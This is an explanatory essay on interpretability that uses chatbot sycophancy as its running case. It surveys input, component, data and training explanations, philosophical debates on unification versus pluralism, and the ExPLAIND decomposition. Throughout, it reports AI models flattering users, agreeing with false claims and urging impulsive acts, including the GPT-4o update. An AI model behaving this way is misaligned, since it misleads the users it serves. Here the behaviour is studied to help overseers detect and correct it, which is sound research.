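# Does interpretability need one unified explanatory framework or many partial ones?

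## What kinds of explanation does interpretability give, and what does oversight need them for?

Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does. It exists because nobody writes the rules a modern chatbot uses to pick its words. Developers design the training process, but as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes, they almost never understand the mechanisms the neural network learns from it. People who oversee these systems need to understand more, because they have to predict, detect, diagnose and correct what the systems do. Interpretability researchers offer them several quite different kinds of explanation for this work.

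### How a network gets its behaviour

A language model takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters, usually billions of numbers, determine how each layer of the network transforms the output of the previous layer. For each prompt, the network uses the same parameters to compute a new set of numbers, called activations. In the transformer, the usual design for chatbots, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a block of artificial neurons, which processes each position separately. Heads and neurons add their outputs to a running total, called the residual stream, which the network converts into probabilities at the end.

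The parameters start as random values. During training, a computer measures how far the network's output is from the desired output (the loss), works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss (the gradient), and moves every parameter slightly in that direction. Each such update is called a gradient step. Developers usually train a chatbot in stages: pre-training on a very large body of text, then supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then a stage that rewards preferred replies. A behaviour therefore has both a mechanism, which runs when someone types a prompt, and a history of which examples changed the parameters and in what order.

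### Four questions about a flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes this behaviour to the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably favoured agreeable replies and weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

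Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a word that covers more than one behavior. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished agreeing with a user's false claim from praising the user, and found that they could strengthen or weaken either inside a model with little effect on the other. Most of the experiments below concern agreement, because experimenters can check it against a right answer.

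An input explanation identifies which parts of a prompt produced an output, such as flattery. A crude way to find them is to delete words and see whether the reply changes. A finer way is attribution, which gives each input feature (or training example, component or training step) a score for its share in the output. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, wrote prompts in which an invented expert endorses a wrong answer, then scored every token with integrated gradients. This method moves the input gradually from a blank baseline to the real prompt and adds up each token's effect along the way. In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, the expert's text had a larger share of the score when the model adopted the wrong answer than when it did not. Within that text, the claim itself scored higher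 than the expert's credentials. With the same words, all five models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came after the question.

The next kind of explanation, a component explanation, names the neurons, attention heads or directions in activation space that produce a behaviour. It has the largest number of methods. The simplest is ablation, in which researchers switch a part off and see what changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two versions of a prompt and copy activations from one run into the other. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used patching on factual questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the opinion began to affect the final position in the prompt at around layer 12, but the model's answer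 was determined only from layer 17. A few early heads carried information about the opinion to that final position. Ablating them removed most of the sycophancy and barely changed accuracy on questions without the user's opinion, though in two other models more heads were involved.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections through which they affect one another. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, traced one whose heads signal that a statement is false, whether the model is judging an isolated claim or responding to a user who believes it. Silencing those heads in the small model Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%. Silencing heads lowered sycophancy in Chen's experiment but raised it in Pandey's, most likely because Chen's heads bring in the user's opinion while Pandey's signal that it is wrong. Someone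 who found only one of these groups would have a true component explanation but a one-sided account of sycophancy.

Probes and steering vectors work on activations directly. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether some property is present. A steering vector is a direction in activation space, often the average difference between activations on flattering and unflattering replies, which researchers add or subtract while the model runs. A probe can detect a property accurately even where steering has little effect. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) distinguished sycophantic from other replies with 99.6% accuracy by probing the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B. Steering the residual stream, however, raised the model's accuracy after a user's challenge only from 42.6% to 46.9%, while steering selected attention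 heads raised it to 53.6%.

Both methods require the researcher to know what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary, and researchers then inspect what each feature responds to. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for sycophancy among them. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The same researchers warned against reading much into the mere existence of a feature, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

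Which training examples taught the chatbot to flatter? To get a data explanation by brute force, one would remove an example, retrain the model and compare, and then do it again for every other example. That is hopeless for a large model. Influence functions, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) set out in *Concept Influence*, estimate the result without retraining. Give one training example z a slightly larger weight ε in the loss. The best-fitting parameters then shift by about −ε H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on that example and H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of a measure of flattery, φ, and dividing by ε gives the example's influence:

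influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For a language model, H is far too large to compute exactly, so influence functions have to be approximated, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found them fragile and inaccurate on larger networks. Kowal and colleagues object that researchers usually start from a single reply, and the method then tends to return training examples that share the reply's wording rather than its meaning. They instead let φ be the activation of a probe direction or an autoencoder feature, so that a component method supplies the target for a data explanation. To test this, they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model, which substantially reduced the unwanted trait.

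Finally, a training explanation describes when and how a behaviour such as the flattery arose during training, including the effect of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) of three open models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after training on human preferences, the stage many researchers had blamed. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

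A behaviour and the machinery behind it need not appear at the same time in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted steering vectors for traits including sycophancy from early checkpoints of OLMo 3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues studied. Usable vectors existed after 0.22% of pre-training and could still steer the finished chatbot. Pandey compared two releases of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found that new post-training had cut sycophancy tenfold but left the heads that register false claims in place. A component explanation would therefore have changed little between those releases.

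### What overseers need from an explanation

Each of these explanations is partial and covers only some of the causes of a behaviour, or only one kind of cause. How much that matters depends on what the explanation is used for. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network in practical terms, as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other goal with it.

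To predict a model's behavior, an explanation must hold for prompts nobody has tried. When Chen and colleagues moved from multiple-choice to free-form questions, eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", without naming another answer, a different set of heads was responsible. Seemingly trivial changes in wording can also have a large effect. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports sycophantic agreement in 93% of cases under casual wording, 5% under neutral wording and 2% under expert wording, so an overseer who had tested only neutral prompts would have predicted almost no sycophancy.

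Detection is less demanding because it needs only a signal that reliably accompanies the fault, whether or not the signal causes it. A probe can therefore be a good detector even where steering hardly works. But an overseer does need to have thought of the fault beforehand. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its pre-release evaluations. The evaluations it did run looked good, trial users liked the update, and the only warning came from expert testers who thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

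Diagnosing a fault means finding its cause, and the right answer depends on the comparison being made. OpenAI investigated why one version of GPT-4o flattered more than the previous version, and pointed to a change in the rewards. Yang and colleagues studied how three other models first became sycophantic, which they attributed mostly to earlier training stages. The two diagnoses are compatible and may be connected, since much of the open models' fine-tuning data came from larger models that had themselves undergone preference training, but Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence. They also examined datasets, scoring training data by how strongly it activated a sycophancy vector, and cautioned that such scores suggest a cause without proving one.

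To correct a model, people need something they can change and some idea of what else will change with it. They do not always need a diagnosis. Before working out what went wrong, OpenAI altered the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model. Where restoring an old version is not an option, an explanation can identify something to change. Nguyen and colleagues built a steering vector from the highest-scoring words and cut sycophancy from 96% to 25% in their best case. The difficulty is that such changes can have side effects. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, a vector meant to suppress sycophancy also reduced agreement with users who were right about hard facts, by 3% under casual wording and by 30% under neutral wording.

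Assurance is the most demanding of the five tasks. It is a justified claim that a system will not fail in a stated way, even in untested situations. A detector that misses some cases is still useful, and so is a correction that works on most prompts. But if an explanation used for assurance leaves out a cause, that cause may be the one that makes the system fail. This is why the argument over whether partial explanations can ever justify trust is sharpest for assurance.

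### Unified and complete

Joining partial explanations together does not necessarily make them complete. An explanation is unified if its parts share one vocabulary, formalism or theory. It is complete, for a given behaviour and range of situations, if it includes every cause that makes a difference. An explanation can have either property without the other, as two invented companies may show.

An explanation can be unified but incomplete. Engineers at one company use a single formula to score every prompt word, attention head, training example and gradient step by how much it changes the probability of a flattering reply. Because the scores share a unit, anyone can compare a head with a document. But the company's chatbot also has a memory that adds notes from a user's past conversations to the prompt, and the engineers ran the formula only on conversations without such notes. The formula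 predicts the replies that new users get, but long-standing users get flattery that it does not account for at all.

At the other company, three teams study the same chatbot but never talk to each other. One has listed all the heads involved, and switching them off stops the flattery on every kind of prompt the company cares about. Another has listed all the training examples that matter, and a model retrained without them does not flatter. The third has worked out at which gradient steps the habit formed and why it formed then. No cause of the flattery is missing, but nobody can say which examples shaped which heads. When the company buys a new batch of conversations, the teams cannot tell whether training on it would rebuild the heads they have learned to switch off. Together, their findings are an incomplete account of the whole network, but as an account of what causes this chatbot's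 flattery, they lack only the connections between the pieces.

Most real explanations are neither unified nor complete, and researchers disagree about whether the lack of unity or the lack of completeness matters more. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the methods for scoring inputs, training data and components are essentially the same few techniques, developed by separate research communities under different names. They argue that a unified view would help both the science and the regulation of AI. Explanatory pluralists hold that one phenomenon can need several legitimate explanations. On their view, an overseer might do better with a probe for detection and a data explanation for diagnosis than with one framework for everything. The dispute is over whether these explanations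 must be joined in a single framework before people can rely on them to oversee AI systems, or whether partial explanations, each good enough for its task, will do.

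## What would it mean for explanations to be unified, and why want it?

People who call for a single framework want different things. Some want a shared vocabulary and toolkit, so that researchers who study inputs, training data and components can recognise each other's methods. Others want one formal object, such as an equation for the model's output, that would yield several kinds of explanation. The most ambitious want one theory from which they could derive the methods. Each of these demands is stronger than the one before, so a good argument for a shared toolkit is not enough to justify a single theory.

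### A shared toolkit

Zhang and colleagues identify perturbation, gradients and linear approximation as the common techniques. Researchers use each to score input features, training examples and model components.

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation: change something and measure the effect | Cover part of an image with a grey square | Leave out one example and retrain | Corrupt the activations, then restore one of them |
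| Gradients: estimate the effect of a small change | Gradient of the output with respect to each feature | Influence functions | Attribution patching, a fast estimate of activation patching |
| Linear approximation: fit a weighted sum to many altered runs | LIME, which includes or excludes each feature | Datamodels, which train on many subsets of the data | COAR, which ablates many sets of components |

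The areas also share difficulties. Suppose two phrases in a prompt each raise the probability of a flattering reply by 10 percentage points alone, and by 80 points together. Deleting either phrase from the full prompt lowers the probability by 70 points, so the two deletion scores add up to 140 points, although the joint effect is 80. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages what a phrase adds when it comes first and when it comes second, which gives each phrase (10 + 70)/2 = 40 points. Researchers have applied the same rule to training examples and to neurons. It takes a lot of computation in every area, because n items have 2ⁿ subsets, and for training examples each subset requires another training run. Comparing the areas also reveals gaps. For example, second derivatives are standard in influence functions, but Zhang and colleagues list no component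 method that uses them.

A shared toolkit does not connect the results, for instance by showing which documents shaped which heads. Zhang and colleagues leave that link to future research, along with the question of when different attributions contradict each other.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss several opposing views. One is that the three areas have done well separately and should stay separate, because each has its own natural comparisons. People who score components want to compare their results with methods for pruning networks, and people who score training data want to compare theirs with methods for choosing a smaller dataset. Zhang and colleagues grant that such comparisons are easier within a field, but answer that a unified view suggests research that nobody would think of from inside one field. Another view is that other classifications are more useful, such as whether a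 method works on any model or only on one type. They reply that this distinction does not apply across all three areas, because component methods always depend on the model's own parts.

They concede that sparse autoencoders fit none of their three techniques, but say the scheme still covers most representative methods. This gap is large. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders, were the most common topic, at 31% of papers, while only 2% dealt with data attribution.

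The last opposing view comes from Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who pointed out in 2024 that research communities use the same words to mean different things. Zhang and colleagues count this as support for their own view, since it attributes the differences to definitions and history rather than to unrelated methods. That seems too quick. Two groups may both compute gradients, but if one is studying what the model responds to and the other is studying what in its training led it to respond that way, using the same calculation does not make their results comparable.

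A shared vocabulary can also describe the whole process of explaining. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) breaks that process into five roles, such as interpreting the data and interpreting the model, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. Zhong says that fitting a method into the scheme does not establish that the method's explanations are faithful to the model or that anyone understands them.

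### One formal object

For input explanations, researchers already have a formal object that covers much of the field. As Zhang and colleagues report, eight well-known methods, including integrated gradients and LIME, all do the same thing: they replace the complicated model f, near the input of interest, with a simple model g. Each method picks the g that minimises the average of

ℓ(f, g, z)

over points z in a neighbourhood of the input, where ℓ measures the mismatch between the two models. The methods differ only in their choice of neighbourhood and of ℓ.

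This explains why two sound methods can disagree. Suppose a chatbot agrees more often the more confident its user sounds, until its rate of agreement levels off. If the user already sounds very confident, a method that measures only the effect of tiny changes will show that confidence makes no difference. A method that compares the prompt with one showing no confidence will show a large effect. Both results are correct, and someone who knows the common formula can see which comparison produced each one.

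Zhang and colleagues suggest that the idea may extend further. Data methods may approximate the model's weights as a function of the training set, and component methods may approximate its predictions as a function of its parts. Even if this hypothesis holds, it would give three approximations over three different spaces. ExPLAIND, a method from 2025, instead starts from one expression for the trained model's output and breaks it down by component, training example and training step.

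### One theory

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) want to derive methods from first principles, following the example of physics. Physicists often find a law by asking what stays the same when something else changes, a property they call a symmetry. Formally, a model f has a symmetry if f(T(z)) = f(z) for every input z and every transformation T in some group. Barbiero and colleagues start with premises about what makes a model interpretable to a particular user, turn these premises into symmetries, and then turn the symmetries into constraints that designers can measure or build in.

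Their worked example is a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time. The model's concepts must match the user's, so if enlarging an apple in a picture raises the user's score for "size", it must raise the model's score too. The concepts must also determine the output. If the model answers "apple" because the object is small and round, changing the background cannot change the answer. Finally, the model may combine concepts only in ways the user can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

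Designers can encourage the symmetries by penalising violations during training, or choose an architecture that guarantees them, even on inputs unlike the training data. Barbiero and colleagues built language models on these principles that performed as well as equivalent opaque ones. They conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how models are designed.

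A property that holds by construction is very useful for assurance, but it holds only relative to the premises, which depend on the user. Barbiero and colleagues compare this to geometry, where changing Euclid's postulates gives a different but equally consistent system. An engineer and a regulator could follow the same procedure and arrive at different theories, so even this strong form of unification leaves room for several explanations. It also doesn't make those explanations complete, because none of the three premises mentions training examples or gradient steps. A model could satisfy all three without anyone knowing where its flattery came from.

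### The case that to explain is to unify

One practical reason to want unity is that, without shared definitions and ways to check explanations, results accumulate but don't form a coherent body of knowledge. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of the papers they analysed proposed a new method, while 11% gave a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. They propose shared definitions and tests, which is much less than a single theory, and stress that different people need different explanations.

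In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, the philosopher of science Michael Friedman (1974) gave a deeper reason to want unified explanations. Physicists can use the kinetic theory of gases to derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, from the laws of mechanics applied to molecules. If they could derive nothing else, Friedman argued, they would only have replaced one brute fact with another. But from the same laws they can also derive how fast gases diffuse and how much heat they absorb, so they have one brute fact where they used to have three. On this view, explanation reduces the number of independent facts that people must simply accept. Understanding is therefore global, because it depends on how many of these facts remain in total. They may be as strange as those of quantum mechanics, provided there are fewer of them.

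Counting facts is difficult because anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman replied that the joined sentence still counts as four, because scientists have separate grounds for accepting each part. This definition had technical problems, and Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, a 1989 essay that develops a 1981 proposal.

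An argument pattern is a derivation with blanks, plus instructions for filling them and a note of which lines are premises and which follow from others. Kitcher's first example is Mendel's genetics. A geneticist names two versions of a gene, one dominant, and says which trait goes with which combination. She then assigns a combination to each parent, gives each version a one-half chance of passing to a given offspring, and calculates how common each trait should be. If both parents carry one copy of each version, three-quarters of the offspring should show the dominant trait. The same pattern works for any other trait that a single gene controls in this way.

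A set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and its patterns are stringent, meaning that they put tight conditions on what may fill the blanks. Without the stringency requirement, a single pattern that admitted any argument would unify the most.

Kitcher also argued against simply collecting causes. Suppose that over a century a city records about 1.04 boys born for every girl. Someone could in principle trace the causal history of every birth and still miss the explanation, which is that natural selection favours roughly equal numbers at reproductive age, and more males die before they reach it. Similarly, someone could list every activation behind every flattering reply and still miss why the model flatters.

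Friedman and Kitcher wrote about unifying many phenomena, whereas the dispute in interpretability is mostly about joining several kinds of explanation of one behaviour. Their argument still applies, though less directly. The invented company's three teams studied the same flattery separately and have three sets of brute facts. A general rule for deriving the attention heads from the training examples would reduce the number of brute facts, and the teams could use it to predict the effect of new training data.

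### The flagpole, and other trouble

A flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ when the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon. With the sun at 45°, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. The equation can be rearranged to give the height from the shadow, h = s tan θ, but nobody thinks the length of the shadow explains the height of the pole. A theory of explanation has to account for this difference.

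Unificationists rule out explaining a pole's height by its shadow by counting patterns of explanation. One pattern derives an object's dimensions from how it came about. For example, someone planned a pole of a certain height and built it accordingly, and it has stood since. This pattern also covers poles in the dark, which cast no shadow. Adding a second pattern that derives height from shadow would yield no new conclusions, and using only that pattern would leave the dimensions of unlit objects unexplained. Kitcher also claimed that our idea of what causes what comes from this ordering of explanations, whereas most people would say that the ordering comes from what causes what.

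Bas van Fraassen concluded instead that whether one thing explains another depends on the question and its context. In his version of the case, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, someone built a tower to a certain height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length, and the shadow seems to explain the height. His critics answered that the builder's wish for the shadow, rather than the shadow itself, explains the height. The example shows that a why-question can be a request for a cause or for a purpose, but not that causes change direction with the interests of the person asking.

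In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward objected that unification gets the direction of explanation right only by luck. From Newton's laws and the planets' present positions, astronomers can calculate where the planets will be and where they were. Both calculations use the same pattern, with the same unifying power, but the present does not explain the past. Woodward also found it odd that whether something counts as an explanation should depend on comparing whole systems of belief. People knew that a thrown rock breaks a window long before anyone had a unified mechanics. In Woodward's own account, an explanation shows how the outcome would change if someone intervened on its causes.

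Overseers have good reason to side with Woodward here. If an activation is strongly correlated with flattering replies, we can infer either one from the other, as with the equation for the shadow. But someone who wants to correct the model has to know what will happen when they change the activation. Genadi and colleagues found that probing and steering can give very different results for the same part of a model, and a more general explanation would not make up for confusing the two.

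Margaret Morrison objects in *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000) that unifying phenomena often doesn't explain them. Maxwell brought light, electricity and magnetism under one theory by using a very general mathematical formalism, which let him leave open what mechanism carried the waves. That generality made the unification possible but left out explanatory detail. Similarly, a formula that scores attention heads, documents and gradient steps alike might cover all of them only because it includes so little about how any of them works.

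Bangu (2016), in *Scientific explanation and understanding*, reports a consensus among philosophers that some form of causal account of explanation is correct, though he disputes it. If the consensus is right, unity is still worth having for prediction and economy, but it cannot be what makes an explanation explanatory.

### Modest and strong pluralism

Pluralists question whether there is one best way to organise what we know. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré argued that things belong to many real kinds at once, and that the right classification depends on the purpose. Botanists long placed garlic in the lily family, but cooks were also right to classify the two separately. In *The Dappled World* (1999), Nancy Cartwright held that physical laws apply under the right conditions, often inside carefully shielded apparatus, and that we have little evidence that they apply everywhere.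 Nobody can calculate from mechanics where a banknote blown across a square will land, and Cartwright saw no reason to assume that a suitable model must exist.

Hasok Chang's case, in *Is Water H2O?* (2012), is more practical. A field that keeps several systems of practice alive has others to fall back on if one fails, and its members can borrow from each other. Chang thinks that chemists gave up the phlogiston theory of burning too early and lost good questions along with it. *Scientific Pluralism* (2006), edited by Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters, argues that a field with many approaches is not necessarily immature, and that researchers have to find out case by case whether a phenomenon allows a single complete account. Longino later did this for research on human behaviour, and Sandra Mitchell did it for biology.

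These arguments can support either modest pluralism, the claim that different questions need different answers, or strong pluralism, the claim that no single account of some phenomena is possible even in principle.

Kitcher could accept modest pluralism, since one small set of patterns might be enough to answer many questions. He disagrees with strong pluralists about an assumption that he openly made out of optimism. He assumed that when one set of patterns yields more conclusions and a rival set is smaller, there is always a further set that has no more patterns than either, has patterns at least as stringent, and yields every conclusion that either one does. Strong pluralists deny this for some domains, and the arguments above don't settle whether it holds for neural networks.

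If only modest pluralism is true, overseers can use different explanations for different tasks, and a common framework may still be worth building. If strong pluralism is true of neural networks, a rule against relying on explanations until someone has unified them would prevent overseers from ever using them.

### Pluralism in interpretability

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) classifies explanations by the part of machine learning they explain and the part they use to explain it. Someone may explain a single output using only the trained model, or explain the model's general behaviour using both the model and its optimiser. Some of these explanations are logically related. A full account of what a model does with every input would entail what it would have done with a slightly different input, so we wouldn't need separate answers to such questions. But nobody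 can take in a full account of a very complex model, so people rely on partial ones. This is a good argument for modest pluralism, but it doesn't support strong pluralism because it rests on human limits. Räz adds that the variety of philosophical theories of explanation does not carry over straightforwardly to machine learning.

*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) sorts explanations by where a person could intervene. Diagnostic explanations identify the mechanisms behind a particular output, and expectation explanations describe general regularities in a model's behaviour. Explication makes an output understandable to the person who receives it. Role explanations concern whether the model should be used for its task at all. Yao compares diagnostic explanations to an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators need but cannot use to determine whether the maintenance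 rules were adequate.

None of Yao's four kinds of explanation is primary, and none reduces to another. This position owes much to Carl Craver's account of explanation in neuroscience. The four kinds still depend on each other, because an explanation that satisfies a user is useless if it does not match what the model computed. Yao's pluralism is modest and contains some unity, since all four kinds are organised by the idea that causes are things people can manipulate. Woodward set the same idea of causation against Kitcher.

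Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, are pluralists about what makes an explanation good. They draw their list of explanatory virtues from four philosophical accounts, and it includes accuracy, simplicity, falsifiability and unification. For an explanation E and observations x₁, x₂ and so on, which together make up x, they define unification as the average, over the data one would expect if E were true, of

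log [ P(x | E) / ∏ P(xᵢ | E) ]

This compares the joint probability of the observations under E with the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose that each of two prompts has an even chance of producing flattery. If the results are independent under E, each joint result has probability ¼, so the ratio is 1 and the score is zero. If E attributes both results to one mechanism, so that either both prompts produce flattery or neither does, each of the two possible joint results has probability ½, so the ratio is 2 and the score is one bit.

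Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that researchers often neglect this virtue. Those who trace circuits, for instance, mostly study one circuit at a time and pay little attention to how circuits combine or share parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for building blocks that recur across tasks, such as induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Models seem to reuse these heads for many purposes.

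However, they require a mechanistic explanation to follow a causal chain step by step before any virtue counts, so unification is not the essence of explanation for them. Deriving the pole's height from its shadow would fail this requirement however much it unified. The unity they recommend is also limited to explanations of components, across prompts and tasks, so a researcher could achieve all of it and still not know which training examples caused the model to develop induction heads.

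## Can one calculation trace behaviour to components, data and training together?

The three teams at the invented company knew which heads, training examples and gradient steps were behind their chatbot's flattery, but none could say which examples had shaped which heads. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a calculation that would make this connection. It splits a model's output into tiny contributions, each belonging to one parameter, one training example and one training step. Adding up these contributions in different ways gives a component, data or training explanation, all in the same unit. The calculation does not cover input explanations.

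### How the decomposition works

A trained model's prediction equals its prediction before training plus the changes made by every training step. The difficulty is dividing each step's change among the parameters and the training examples.

Suppose that step s moves the parameters from θₛ to θₛ₊₁. Imagine moving them there gradually, in a straight line, and averaging along the way how sensitive the prediction for an input x is to each parameter. (Integrated gradients do the same with the input instead of the parameters.) Eichin and colleagues call this average the test feature map:

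φₛ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x; θₛ + t(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)) dt

The exact change in the prediction is the sum, over all parameters, of each parameter's average sensitivity multiplied by the distance it moved. Using the sensitivity at the start of the step would give only an approximation, because sensitivity changes as the parameters move.

The next task is to divide the movement itself among the training examples. In plain gradient descent this is easy, since the movement is the learning rate times the sum of the examples' loss gradients, with the sign reversed. Developers usually train language models with an optimiser such as AdamW, which is more complicated. AdamW averages each gradient with earlier ones, so an example goes on moving the parameters after the step at which the model saw it. It also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. For example k, the training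 feature map takes both of these into account:

τₛ(k) = Σᵢ α(s, i) ∇Lₖ(θᵢ) / (√vₛ + ε)

The sum runs over every step i, up to and including s, at which example k was in the batch. The weight α(s, i) includes the learning rate and shrinks by a constant factor with each step after i. In one of the experiments below, that factor is 0.98, so a gradient has half its original weight after about 34 steps. The term vₛ is the running average of squared gradients, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

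AdamW also pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. This is weight decay, a form of regularisation, and it does not come from any training example. It therefore gets a term of its own, rₛ, which is the learning rate times the strength of the decay times θₛ. The full identity is

f_final(x) = f_start(x) − Σₛ Σₖ φₛ(x) · τₛ(k) − Σₛ φₛ(x) · rₛ

Researchers call this kind of formula a path kernel. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and here a training example counts as similar to x if the two have similar gradients along the path the parameters took during training. Pedro Domingos derived an approximate version in 2020, and Bell and colleagues derived an exact one in 2023, but the exact version did not cover AdamW, weight decay or training in small batches. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) points out that a formula introduces errors of its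 own when it does not match the real optimiser, batches or learning rates.

Each product φₛ(x) · τₛ(k) is a sum over parameters, so the decomposition gives one number for every combination of training step, parameter, training example, test input and output. Eichin and colleagues call this table the tensor of influences. Summing over steps and parameters gives a score for each training example. Summing over steps and examples gives a score for each parameter, and these can be added up to score a whole layer. Two or three axes can also be kept. For example, the company could calculate how much one batch of conversations contributed to a flattering reply, through one attention layer, during the last thousand steps. The same method works for the loss, the gap between two outputs and activations inside the network.

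### A model small enough to check by hand

A simple case is the model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with both parameters starting at zero. Example A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1, and example B has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. The loss is ½(f − y)², summed over the two examples. Training consists of two steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.5, using both examples in each step. It uses no weight decay, so the last term of the identity is zero.

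At first the model predicts 0 for both examples. A's gradient is (−1, 0) and B's is (−2, −2), so the first step takes the parameters to (1.5, 1). The model now predicts 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B, both 0.5 too high. A's gradient becomes (0.5, 0) and B's becomes (0.5, 0.5). The second step takes the parameters to (1, 0.75), and the final prediction for the input (1, 1) is 1.75.

For this input the prediction is θ₁ + θ₂, so the test feature map is always (1, 1), and each contribution is the amount by which an example moved a parameter. A positive number in this table means that the change raised the prediction.

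| Contribution | Through θ₁ | Through θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A, first step | 0.50 | 0 |
| B, first step | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, second step | −0.25 | 0 |
| B, second step | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The table's entries add up to 1.75 however we group them. Examples A and B contribute 0.25 and 1.50, the two parameters contribute 1.00 and 0.75, and the two steps contribute 2.50 and −0.75.

If we retrain the model without A, the first step takes the parameters to (1, 1), where the model fits B exactly, so the second step changes nothing and the prediction is 2.00. Removing A therefore raises the prediction, even though A's share of the original prediction was positive.

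This happens because A pushes θ₁ up at the first step, which makes the model overshoot on B. At the second step, B's gradient corrects the overshoot. The decomposition assigns that correction to B, although it would not have happened without A. The arithmetic is correct, but the shares only measure what each example's gradients did in this training run, not what would happen in a run without A. A's effect also depends on what else is in the data. Training on A alone raises the prediction for (1, 1) from 0 to 0.75.

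An exact decomposition is therefore not a causal claim, at least in Woodward's sense, in which an explanation shows what would change under an intervention. In this example, the parameter shares are better at predicting the effect of an intervention. Setting θ₁ to zero in the finished model lowers the prediction by 1.00, exactly θ₁'s share. The two match because the model is linear and its parameters started at zero, but they aren't guaranteed to match in a deep network.

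### What the method found in real networks

Eichin and colleagues first checked that the contributions add up to the model's output. A computer has to approximate the integral in the test feature map by averaging gradients at several points along the line. With 10 points, the sums reproduced 99.7% of the decisions of a network that tells cats from dogs and 99.8% of those of a network that reads handwritten digits, but only 74.8% of the answers of a small transformer that does arithmetic. With 100 points, they reproduced every decision of all three. These results confirm the theorem and the code, but they are weak evidence that the individual contributions are informative, because the shares in the two-parameter model also add up perfectly.

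Pruning is a better test because it changes the model. Eichin and colleagues ranked the digit-reading network's parameters by their scores and set the lowest-ranking ones to zero, except in the output layer, removing between 70% and 99% of the parameters. Accuracy was about as good as with a well-known pruning method that retrains the network after each round of cuts, and the outputs stayed closer to the original network's than that method's did. The parameter scores therefore give some information about the effect of removing parameters.

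Their main case study is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. They trained the small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using 4,000 of the 6,328 possible pairs. By about step 800 it answered nearly all the training pairs correctly, but almost none of the others. Its accuracy on the other pairs then climbed, reaching 100% at step 1,939.

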